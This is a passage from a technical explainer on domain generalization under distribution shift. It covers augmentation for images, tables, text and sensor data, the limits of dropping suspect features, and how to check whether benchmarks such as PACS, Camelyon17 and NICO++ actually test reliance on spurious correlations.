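Gao and colleagues randomly changed the colour of the tissue stain in microscope slides, which they call a targeted augmentation. On slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, tumour detection accuracy was 90.5 percent with this augmentation, compared with 75.3 percent for the best of the other methods they tried. When they started from a large CLIP model, accuracy was 96.0 percent without the stain changes and 97.1 percent with them, so pretraining had apparently supplied most of the same robustness.

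### Experiments that separate augmentation from method

Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, asked whether domain generalization methods still help when ordinary training includes good augmentation. They added style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another, to ordinary training and to four domain generalization methods, taking the styles only from the training domains. The table gives average accuracy in percent on PACS with a ResNet-18.

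| Method | Crops and flips only | With style transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.5 | 84.3 |
| Rotation (also learns to recognize how far an image is turned) | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| DG-MMLD (feature alignment) | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Epi-FCR (meta-learning) | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| DDAIG (images generated to confuse a domain classifier) | 79.7 | 83.6 |

Before the change, all four methods beat ordinary training, by up to 3.3 points, but afterwards none did. With the older AlexNet, one method still led by 0.3 points. Most of the improvement in ordinary training came from the sketches, where accuracy rose from 67.0 to 81.6 percent, while accuracy on photographs fell by about a point.

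The result on VLCS is more relevant to other kinds of data. The photo collections in VLCS differ in camera, lighting and viewpoint, and adding style transfer to ordinary training changed accuracy from 72.5 to 72.3 percent. Cappio Borlino and colleagues conclude that augmenting style doesn't help when the domains don't differ in style. The four methods also did no better than ordinary training on VLCS, with or without style transfer.

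Recent work on medical images shows a similar pattern. In *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked*, Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) tested Colorist, a simple augmentation that gives each colour channel of one image the mean and standard deviation of the same channel in another. A pixel value x becomes (x − μ_c)·σ_s/σ_c + μ_s, where c marks the original image and s the one that supplies the colours. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average accuracy across classes, from 0 to 1. The last column averages the results for seven distribution shifts and a group of datasets without a shift.

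| Training | Tumours, new hospital | Blood cells, new source | From bone marrow to blood cells | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| DomainBed's ERM | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| RSC, the best of four other DomainBed methods | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Greyscale | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Colour jitter | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Colorist | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

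Greyscale cut accuracy to a third on one blood-cell task and more than doubled it on the other. Both tasks have thirteen classes of cells and differ mainly in where the training images came from. So even with images, knowing the subject matter is not enough to tell whether removing a feature will help. Doerrich and colleagues found that changing the colours helped more than changing the training method. They did not combine the DomainBed methods with Colorist, so those methods might still improve accuracy further when used with it. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), an earlier benchmark, also found that ERM improved considerably with simple stain augmentation.

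Simple augmentation does not always perform as well as more elaborate methods. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on street scenes from a video game and tested them on real streets. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU, in percent). With a ResNet-101, restyling the scenes with thousands of paintings and varying the colours raised mIoU from 30.5 to 41.4. WildNet and DIDEX, which are more elaborate, reached 44.9 and 47.5, but those figures come from other papers, so some of the difference may be due to other training conditions.

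Eisenhardt and colleagues also compared painting styles with plain colour distortion. In one ResNet-50, colour distortion alone gave 6.4 points of the full recipe's 9.2-point gain. In a vision transformer it gave only 1.3 of 4.9 points, so the value of an augmentation also depends on the network.

In robotics, the results in *ExoGS* (2026) match what the first condition predicts. The paper reports that colour jitter helped most when a robot arm trained on partly synthetic images had to work in the real world, because colour and lighting differed between the two. Varying the objects' positions added little because the training data already contained many.

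Some new methods change both the augmentation and the training objective. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) combines contrastive learning across domains with stronger augmentation than usual, and its ablation shows that the stronger augmentation contributes to the result. Such an ablation is useful to readers who work with tables, because only the part of a gain that remains without image augmentation could transfer to their data.

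### Tables

When the label is a later outcome that can't be determined from the row, such as readmission, the second condition becomes a claim about what would have happened to a hypothetical patient.

**Column noise** adds small random amounts to numerical values. Adding two or three units to a blood pressure reading is safe, because a second reading a minute later could differ by as much. But noise can make the label wrong when a threshold on the altered value defines it. For example, if the label "diabetes" means a long-term blood sugar value (HbA1c) of at least 6.5 percent, noise can raise a patient's value from 6.4 to 6.7 while the label remains "no diabetes".

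**Column permutation** shuffles the values of one column across the rows. It is the closest counterpart to random recolouring. After shuffling, the column carries no information about the rest of the row or the label, so

P(Y | other columns, shuffled column) = P(Y | other columns),

and the best prediction ignores it. Shuffling the number of the billing desk leaves a readmission label as true as before. Shuffling age can produce a two-year-old with forty years of smoking, and shuffling the number of earlier admissions can attach the outcome of a chronically ill patient to a record that shows none.

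*VIP-COP* (2026), a method for choosing which rows and columns to give a pretrained tabular model, uses both operations for a different purpose. It corrupts the training data with noisy copies of columns and with permuted columns to test how well the method withstands irrelevant data. The noise in the copies has three times the variance of the original column. The paper notes that making the noise realistic would require knowing how each dataset came about. An augmentation meant to imitate a new hospital requires the same knowledge.

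**Mixup** averages two rows and their labels. For two readmitted patients aged 60 and 64 with similar test results, the average is a plausible third patient. But low and high blood potassium are both dangerous, and averaging a patient at 2.5 millimoles per litre with one at 6.5 gives a normal 4.5 with the label "high risk". Diagnosis codes are a bigger problem, since the average of codes 3 and 7 may be the code for an unrelated disease. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) makes the same point about SMOTE, an older technique that adds rows to a rare class by interpolating between neighbours. It also describes TabCutMix, which exchanges some values between rows instead of averaging them, and a variant that groups related columns and exchanges them together. The variant could keep pregnancy and sex consistent, for example, but it still assumes that the exchange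 doesn't change the outcome.

**Synthetic rows** come from a model trained to imitate the table. They are most common where one class is rare. Ihsan (2025), in *Boosting Predictive Performance on Tabular Data through Data Augmentation*, notes that they can improve predictions for that class, although many generators work poorly on tables that mix numbers and categories. A synthetic row has a correct label if the generator has captured how the outcome depends on the columns. If it has missed an interaction, such as two drugs that are harmful only together, it will label some dangerous records as safe. Adding many rows of the rare class also creates an artificial label shift, so a model trained on the expanded table overstates the risk unless someone corrects its probabilities.

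In *Causal Data Augmentation for Robust Fine-Tuning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Bühler, Purucker and Hutter (2026) compared real and synthetic rows for fine-tuning Mitra, a model pretrained for tabular data. They used 33 tables with at most 600 training rows each. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, real rows raised normalized AUROC by a median of 0.10, while synthetic rows lowered it by a median of 0.01 (CTGAN), 0.04 (TabEBM) or 0.09 (TableAugment), depending on the generator.

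The best result, +0.12, came from an equal mixture of real rows and rows from a causal model that Bühler and colleagues had fitted to each table. The advantage over real rows alone is small compared with the variation between tables (standard deviation 0.63 for the mixture and 0.98 for real rows). Rows from the causal model alone also gave a negative median, so part of the benefit may come from keeping the real data. The researchers split each table at random, so none of these numbers measures accuracy under a distribution shift.

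Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* that, under a shift, a generator trained to resemble the old data will also reproduce its outdated correlations, and that adding the generated rows can amplify them. In the shape-and-colour example, a perfect generator would produce more pictures in which colour matches the label 90 percent of the time.

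Cao and colleagues' remedy is to guide the generator towards patterns that predict the label equally well in several groups of rows. They form the groups by dividing the columns into invariant and domain-specific ones. In data on jet engines, the domain-specific columns are the recorded operating conditions. A dataset on truck faults has no column that describes the domain, so the method has to cluster the rows by some substitute. They also assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, which excludes the Y|X-shifts that are common in tables.

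Alterations that imitate how hospitals record data are safer than any that change the facts about a patient. One hospital may round weights to the nearest five kilograms, and another may leave the smoking field empty when the answer is no. Rounding some weights or blanking some smoking fields in training doesn't change what happened to the patient. This could prepare a model for new recording habits, though not for a population in which the same record carries a different risk. Blanking is less suitable for some test results, because doctors order certain tests only when they are worried, so a missing result can be informative.

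### Text

**Synonym replacement** swaps words for others with a similar meaning. It can change "an excellent film" to "a superb movie" and preserve the praise. But if a reviewer complains that a plot twist "felt cheap", changing the phrase to "felt inexpensive" makes it unnatural. In a medical note, a "negative" test result is usually good news, and replacing "negative" with "bad" reverses the meaning.

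**Back-translation** translates a text into another language and back, which changes the sentence structure as well as the words. "I would buy this again" may come back as "I'd purchase it another time", with the same sentiment. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a sentence translated through Turkish can come back with the wrong one. This is harmless if the label is the sentiment of a review, but it matters if the task is to decide which person a pronoun refers to.

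**Paraphrase by a language model** can change the style of a whole text, for example by rewriting a newspaper review as a social media post. It is the most similar of the three to style transfer, and a researcher who expects a particular new domain can ask for text in that domain's style. However, the model may also change the content, for example by turning "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" or correcting the spelling mistakes that a detector of fraudulent emails relies on.

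Text can be easier to alter than a table, even when the label is a later outcome. Rewording a discharge letter doesn't change whether the patient came back, so the readmission label still holds if the paraphrase keeps the facts. The hospital group could train on reworded letters to make a model less sensitive to the phrases that doctors in its five hospitals favour. Like rounding a weight, rewording only covers differences in how people record information about patients, so it doesn't help if patients with the same letter face a higher risk in the sixth hospital.

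### Sensor signals

Sensor signals are closer to images, because many differences between devices have a simple physical form. The table gives one example of each kind for four common alterations.

| Alteration | Label stays true | Label becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating the axes of a motion sensor | Walking, with the wristband on the other way round | Standing or lying down, which a sensor on the thigh distinguishes by the direction of gravity |
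| Scaling the amplitude | A bird call recorded with a more sensitive microphone | The severity of a machine fault, judged by the strength of the vibration |
| Time-warping (stretching or compressing the signal) | Walking at a slower pace | A normal heart rate of 80, stretched to 40 beats per minute |
| Jitter (adding random noise) | Running, recorded with a cheaper sensor | An irregular heartbeat, if the noise imitates or hides the small waves that identify it |

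An alteration can also keep the label true but produce a signal unlike any that a real device would produce. For example, stretching a vibration recording does not accurately imitate a motor running at a lower speed. The vibrations from the rotating parts slow down with the motor, but the housing still resonates at its own frequencies, and stretching the recording lowers those too. The alteration therefore fails the test that Ilse and colleagues set for images.

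Gao and colleagues trained a model to recognize birds in sound recordings from nine microphones and tested it on recordings from other microphones. To augment the training data, they pasted bird calls onto other recordings and imitated changes in microphone sensitivity. This raised the macro F1 score from 27.8 percent to 33.7 percent when the background could come from any region, and to 37.8 percent when it came from the same region as the call. Background sounds such as Amazon insects help to identify a bird, and taking the background from the same region preserves that information.

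On held-out recordings from the training microphones, the worse version scored 76.0 percent and the better one 75.6 percent, so in-distribution accuracy gave no reason to keep the regions separate. The researchers did so because of what they knew about birds. Among the generic augmentations they tried, noise reduction and random frequency filters worked well, while SpecAugment, which blanks out parts of a recording, lowered the score.

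### Why dropping the suspect column is not a full substitute

With tabular data, one can sometimes drop an unreliable column instead of augmenting it. Fully permuting a column makes it useless to the model, so dropping it has the same effect with less work. The same holds for images when someone can isolate the unreliable feature. On Colored MNIST, training on grey images worked about as well as varying the hue.

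It is hard to know which column to drop. It is common knowledge that colour doesn't decide whether something is a dog, and this holds for almost any collection of dog pictures, but each column of a table has to be judged separately. For example, nothing in the American retailer's records from before the promotion showed that the relation between emailed discounts and departures was about to reverse.

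The column may also be worth keeping. Suppose colour in the earlier example is a column that is 90 percent reliable now. In the new domain, its reliability will fall to 10 percent with probability p and otherwise stay the same. Keeping the column gives an expected accuracy of 0.9 − 0.8p, and dropping it gives 0.75, so dropping it is better only if p is above about 19 percent. Someone who cares more about the worst case than the average would drop it at a lower p, but either way the decision depends on an estimate of p.

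The training domains give limited help with this estimate. Applied to a table, the selection procedure of Ilse and colleagues would remove the columns that best predict which hospital a record came from. If one hospital has older patients, the procedure would remove age, although the relation between age and readmission may be the same at every hospital.

Gao and colleagues show how hard it is to learn the difference from a few domains. In their linear model, some features vary between domains and help to predict the outcome, others vary and don't, and the training data contain D domains with unlimited examples from each. If p_dom is the number of features that vary and D is smaller than p_dom, ordinary training has an expected excess error of at least

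C · (1 − D/p_dom),

where C is the excess error of a model that ignores all of these features. With five hospitals and 50 such columns, that is at least 90 percent of C, however many patients each hospital has treated. With so few domains, a useless column can match the outcome across all five hospitals by chance. If someone who knows the subject can point out the useless columns, the error depends on the number of useful ones instead, and falls roughly as (log D)/D once there are enough domains.

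Dropping columns also limits how accurate a model can be. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* that if unstable features carry information that the stable ones lack, the best predictor in each domain uses both. This only partly supports keeping the unstable features, because the best way to use them differs between domains and a model has no data from the new domain.

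For medical scans, Diaz and colleagues give the network both the raw image and features from a pretrained model that stay stable between scanners, and blank out some of these inputs at random during training. They prove that, under certain conditions, the network can't then ignore the stable features, but not that it stops relying on the unstable ones when both are present. Occasional grey pictures had the same weakness in the shape-and-colour example. Still, they found that stable features alone did no better than raw images with extensive augmentation. A hospital group could likewise blank out suspect columns in some training records, but it would need a held-out hospital to test whether this works better than dropping the columns.

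## Checking whether a benchmark contains the shift a method is meant to handle

IRM, feature alignment and dropping a suspect column all discard some information that predicts the label in the training domains, with the aim of improving accuracy in other domains. A benchmark can show whether this is worthwhile only if the discarded information would have misled a model in the test domain. On most image benchmarks, that information apparently would not have misled a model, at least on average, as a plot of many models' accuracies shows.

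### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution against its accuracy on data from a different distribution. For many shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line. Among models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variance in accuracy on a newer test set made in nearly the same way. The figure was 98.4 percent for satellite images from later years. For photographs from new wildlife cameras, it was 88.1 percent among pretrained models and 53.6 percent among models trained from scratch. Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding data moved models along the line.

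Both axes of these plots use a probit scale, which places an accuracy a at Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50 percent is at 0, 84.1 percent at 1 and 97.7 percent at 2. The scale stretches the region near 100 percent, where a trend would have to bend on ordinary axes. If a benchmark's line runs one unit below the diagonal, a model with 84.1 percent in-distribution accuracy has 50 percent out-of-distribution accuracy, and a model with 97.7 percent in-distribution has 84.1 percent out-of-distribution. A gain of 13.6 points in-distribution therefore goes with a gain of 34.1 points out-of-distribution.

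Researchers read this pattern as support for ordinary training. Every model loses accuracy under the shift, but models with higher in-distribution accuracy still do better after it. ERM trains for in-distribution accuracy, so a larger network or more data improves accuracy both with and without the shift, and a special method is useful only if it lifts a model above the line. Miller and colleagues left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the best or only way to raise out-of-distribution accuracy.

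Their clearest exception was Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from several hospitals on which changing the stain colours helped so much. Models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent on slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found models on Camelyon17 for which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They found the same on four of five other datasets. In such cases, the model with the best validation score on the training domains can perform badly on a new domain.

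### When relying on a spurious feature still pays

The example with shape and colour shows how a benchmark can have a distribution shift and still reward the wrong model. Shape matches the label in 75 percent of pictures everywhere, and colour matches it in 90 percent of the training pictures. Let q be the share of test pictures in which colour matches. A model that follows colour on a random share t of the pictures and shape on the rest has

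in-distribution accuracy 0.75 + 0.15t

out-of-distribution accuracy 0.75 + (q − 0.75)t.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the model moves along a line with slope (q − 0.75)/0.15 on ordinary axes.

| Colour matches the label in the test domain (q) | Colour classifier | Shape classifier | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | −1 |
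| 10% | 10% | 75% | −4.33 |

If colour's reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent, the colour classifier loses ten percentage points of accuracy but still ranks first, so a method that successfully ignored colour would appear to have failed. If the reliability falls to 10 percent, the colour classifier ranks last.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make this argument in general form. Write g for a model that uses only stable features and h for one that also uses a spurious feature, with h more accurate in the training domains. The benchmark favours g only if

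accuracy of h in the test domain < accuracy of g in the test domain.

Otherwise they call the benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on such features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states in words a similar condition, that the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the example, the correlation with colour reverses when q is below 50 percent and is weak enough when q is between 50 and 75 percent.

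Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account for general readers, describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the test hospital's X-rays also come mostly from treated patients, a model that detects the tube rather than the collapsed lung will do well there. The benchmark would have to include enough untreated patients to reveal this.

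Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. Most of the audited datasets showed accuracy on the line. For new benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, which are outside events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic. The American retailer's promotion was one such event.

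A text experiment in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) shows how much a test set's composition matters. In the training data, an actor cue was correlated with the label. The table gives accuracy in percent on three kinds of test text.

| Test text | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4 | 67.1 |

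With equal weights, ERM averages 73.4 percent and IRM 70.4, so ERM would rank first on the benchmark. But IRM does almost ten points better when the cue reverses, so it is still the better choice for someone who expects that to happen.

Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. If the new domain will resemble the one in the benchmark, with colour 80 percent reliable, the colour classifier is the better model to deploy, and some researchers would say that a correlation which still holds there isn't spurious. The same dispute exists over whether to use only features that cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that models with all available features beat models with only causal features, both in and out of domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that in their datasets the non-causal features had little or no concept shift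 (Y|X-shift), so ignoring them brought no benefit. Both can be right, because Nastl and Hardt's result supports using all features under shifts like theirs but is little evidence about shifts that reverse a correlation.

### OODSelect and the groups behind an average

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide groups of examples with the opposite trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups with a procedure they call OODSelect. For each dataset they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same training domains, and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then fixed a number S and searched for the S test examples that minimize

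corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the chosen examples),

where the correlation runs across models and the accuracies are on the probit scale. There are too many subsets to try them all. The procedure therefore gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty when they don't add up to S.

The table shows the correlation for the whole test set and the largest subset for which it was −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

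| Test domain | Correlation, whole set | Size of subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |
| VLCS, LabelMe | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita, one location | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| CivilComments, toxic online comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
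| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |

The subset covers more than half of the test set only for the chest X-rays. The rank correlation is positive for PACS and one of the Camelyon17 hospitals, so the inverse trend in those two cases depends on a few models with unusual accuracies. The results for comments and X-rays are much stronger. In a slightly smaller set of 50,000 X-rays, 70 percent of the total, both correlations are below −0.8.

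Such a search selects examples because they show an inverse trend, so the trend could be due to chance. If it were, it would not recur in models that were not used to select the examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by choosing the examples with some models and computing the correlations with others. The inverse trend persisted. On the X-rays, it also persisted when the two groups of models had different architectures, though it was weaker. Random subsets of the same size nearly always kept the positive trend.

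New models don't rule out mislabelled images as another explanation. When an image has the wrong label, an accurate model gives the true class and the benchmark counts it as an error. The researchers point out that the examples models misclassified most often had a correlation near zero. That rules out images that every model gets wrong, but not mislabelled images whose wrong label weaker models sometimes match by accident. This is a real possibility for the X-rays, because the correlation was −0.44 even among the 7,500 most misclassified ones, and Cohen and colleagues had found that X-ray labels differ between datasets. The clinical records in the X-ray data give only modest help. One group of lung conditions, "Pleural Other", was more common in the chosen subset (68 percent) than in the full set (61 percent).

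There is good evidence that an average can hide large groups on which the seemingly better models do worse, but weaker evidence that spurious features are always the cause. The preprint's abstract states that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, and the published version softens this slightly to "can be".

The inverse trend also depends on how the models were trained. Vision-language models that were not trained on these datasets showed positive correlations on the selected images, between 0.62 and 1.00. They may not have learned the shortcuts in the training domains, or their web training data may have included the test images. A hospital could use such a subset as a target for improvement. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* notes that an organization that knows where its model performs poorly can use this to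 improve the model. But finding the subset takes labelled data from the new domain and hundreds of trained models, which a benchmark designer can obtain more easily than a hospital can.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Another approach is to measure the shift in a dataset before comparing any methods on it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two environments, such as pencil lines when the training data are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different labels, such as the colours in Colored MNIST. With p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution and z for the features that don't determine the label, the definitions are

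D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values z that occur in only one environment

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both.

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to feature values that are rare in either environment.

In the shape-and-colour example, suppose half the pictures are red and half green in both environments. Both colours occur in both environments, so D_div is 0, and D_cor equals the absolute change in colour's reliability. It is 0.1 when the reliability falls from 90 to 80 percent and 0.8 when it falls from 90 to 10 percent. The shape classifier scores higher than the colour classifier only if D_cor exceeds 0.15. But D_cor would also be 0.3 if colour's reliability rose from 60 to 90 percent, which wouldn't harm the colour classifier. Because D_cor measures the size of a change but not its direction, a large value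 doesn't guarantee that the stable model will score higher on the benchmark.

To estimate the two quantities for real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which environment an example came from, given its input and label. This pushes the network to extract features whose relation to the label differs between environments. They then estimate the density of these features in each environment and apply the definitions. Most datasets have mainly one kind of shift. PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 have mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, NICO (photographs of objects in different contexts) and a modified version of the face dataset CelebA have mainly correlation shift. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that looks just like the original ImageNet, has a noticeable amount of correlation shift.

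OoD-Bench compared ERM with 15 other methods on two groups of datasets, and most methods beat ERM on at most one group. On the four datasets with diversity shift, each method gained a point for every dataset on which it beat ERM and lost one for every dataset on which it did worse. RSC and MMD came first with +2, IRM and group DRO scored −1, and MLDG came last with −4. These scores ignore the size of the differences. MMD's average accuracy is 0.8 percentage points below ERM's, because it was 4.3 points worse on Terra Incognita and better by much less on the other three.

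Ye and colleagues recommend testing every method on both kinds of dataset, and suggest that the mixture of shifts may explain why DomainBed found so little progress over ERM. However, they chose models by training-domain validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, but used test-domain data for Colored MNIST and CelebA, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from the selection rule. In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST vanished when models were selected without test-domain data.

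The amount of training data also matters. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that IRM beat ERM on a version of Colored MNIST by three points with 500 training examples and by one point with 2,000. The paper suggests that specialized methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and changes a lot, as colour does, and are less suited to the subtler shifts in most DomainBed datasets.

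The division into two kinds is still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, and traces correlation shift to a hidden variable that influences both a feature and the label, much like the unrecorded job security in the loan example. But Ye and colleagues assume that some features determine the label by the same rule in every environment, and that the proportions of the labels don't change. In the loan example, there may be no recorded column with a stable relation to default. The formula would still give a large correlation shift for such a table, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the table contains a stable relation for a method like IRM to find.

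### Why NICO++ counts a low concept shift as a merit

*NICO++* (2022) introduced the collection of photographs that Yu and colleagues used, which is grouped by background and conditions, and two measures for comparing datasets. Covariate shift is the difference between the inputs of two domains, and concept shift is the difference between their labelling rules. The paper estimates concept shift by fitting one model to the source domains and another to the target domain. By these measures, changes of background in NICO++ shift the inputs about as much as changes of style in PACS and DomainNet, and NICO++ has much less concept shift than the other datasets. In a plot of nine datasets by both measures, the 2023 version of *NICO++* presents high covariate shift combined with low concept shift as an advantage.

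No method can prepare for an arbitrary change in P(Y|X). Suppose there are two possible versions of the hospital group's sixth hospital, with identical patient records but the opposite outcome for each record. Any prediction that is right in one version is wrong in the other, so a model's accuracies in the two versions add up to 100 percent. The data from the five known hospitals can't reveal which version is real. If a benchmark consisted of such cases, differences between methods would be due to luck. *NICO++* bounds the loss of accuracy in a new domain and describes the part that comes from concept shift as one that algorithms can't remove. Excluding concept shift from a benchmark makes the comparison between methods fairer.

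A good score on a benchmark designed to exclude Y|X-shift doesn't show whether a method can handle data that have one. Such a benchmark also leaves out the cases between no change in the relation between inputs and outcome and an arbitrary change. In Colored MNIST, a model fitted to the two training domains, where colour reliably predicts the label, would follow colour, and a model fitted to the test domain would follow it in reverse. The two models would disagree on nearly every digit, so the dataset would presumably have a high concept shift and count as a poor benchmark. Yet digit shape gives a stable rule, and some methods may be better than others at finding it. Real records may well be mixed in the same way, with only some columns keeping their relation to the outcome across domains.

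The measure may also overstate how much labelling rules differ between domains in image datasets. *NICO++* finds considerable concept shift in the older datasets, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz thought the domain probably doesn't affect which label is right for an image. A model fitted to photographs may give different predictions from one fitted to sketches because it wasn't trained on sketches, even if people would label both kinds of image by the same rule. With finite data, comparing fitted models can't fully distinguish a changed rule from an unfamiliar input.

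### Plotting accuracies for each domain

A reader who has a benchmark's data can check it without these measures by plotting in-distribution against out-of-distribution accuracy for a few dozen models. The models should differ in type, hyperparameters, training method and the features they can use. Each held-out domain needs its own plot, with both axes on the probit scale.

If models' out-of-distribution accuracy rises with their in-distribution accuracy along a tight line, the benchmark ranks models much as an ordinary validation set would. A new method then deserves credit for how far it lies above the line, not for its accuracy alone, since a larger network would also have raised the accuracy. If out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises, validation on the training domains will tend to pick the worse models. If the two are only loosely related, as on Camelyon17,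 one trained model is weak evidence about a method, and the comparison needs several random seeds.

A rising line can come mostly from weak models. Networks that have barely learned the task do badly on both axes, and including many of them produces a high correlation even if the best models show no trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' results for VLCS may show this effect, since the ordinary correlation for the whole test set is 0.95 but the rank correlation is only 0.61. Redrawing the plot with only the models that someone might deploy can help check for this.

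Noisy labels together with nuisance features can be enough to produce a falling line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower accuracy in the held-out domain, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows. This matters for medical and financial records, which often contain wrong or missing outcomes. A falling line also doesn't show which feature is responsible, so the most useful addition to the plot is a model that can't use the suspect feature, such as one trained on greyscale images or on a table without the suspect column. If that model is less accurate than the others in distribution but more accurate in the held-out domain, the benchmark does test reliance on that feature.

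Whether a benchmark exposes a spurious feature depends on the training domains as well as the held-out one. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports an experiment that added a second domain with reversed colours to Colored MNIST. Accuracy on the worst domain then came much closer to the median, because holding out one reversed domain left the other in the training data. A benchmark with many domains can fail to expose a spurious feature for the same reason. The extra domain helps the model but hides how it would perform without that domain.

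All of this requires labels from the held-out domain. If those are missing and the models are neural networks, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial substitute. It plots how often pairs of models agree on the new data against how often they agree on the old data, which requires no labels. It finds that when these points lie on a line, the models' accuracies tend to lie on a similar line. But models that share a shortcut can agree and all be wrong, so a small labelled sample is safer if a reversal is a concern.

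The hospital group could make five such plots from its own records, holding out a different hospital each time and including some models trained without the columns it distrusts. If four plots rise and one falls, the model with the best validation score would probably still do best on average, but the hospital whose plot falls would be the one to investigate before the group opens its sixth.

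## Measuring which kinds of shift an application has

A plot of many models' accuracies shows whether a shift changes their ranking, but not what changed in the data. Someone with labelled records from two domains can learn more about what changed by comparing the proportions of the labels, training a classifier to tell the domains apart, and splitting the loss of accuracy into the parts due to X-shift and Y|X-shift. The hospital group has no records from its sixth hospital, but it can compare its five hospitals in pairs. If similar patients have different risks of readmission at the five, the group should expect the risks to differ at the sixth too.

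### Comparing the labels and the inputs

Suppose 15 percent of 2,000 patients at one hospital and 20 percent of 2,000 at another were readmitted within a month. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15 · 0.85/2000 + 0.20 · 0.80/2000), or 1.2 percentage points, so the five-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It doesn't prove a label shift, though, because the second hospital may have older patients. Comparing the distribution of inputs within each label across the two hospitals can test for this, since a label shift leaves that distribution unchanged.

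Without labels from the second domain, one can estimate the proportion of each label there only by assuming that P(X|Y) has not changed, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) do in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. In the earlier cough example, if the share of people who cough rises from 13.5 to 24 percent, this assumption implies that the share who are sick has risen from 5 to 20 percent. But the share who cough would also rise to 24 percent if the disease had not spread and a harmless cold made 21 percent of healthy people cough, instead of 10 percent.

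To compare the inputs, the group pools equal numbers of records from two hospitals and trains an ordinary classifier to predict which hospital each record came from. Accuracy near 50 percent on held-out records means the classifier found no difference, and accuracy near 100 percent means the inputs hardly overlap. The columns it relies on most suggest what differs, but these columns, such as the billing desk number, may have nothing to do with readmission.

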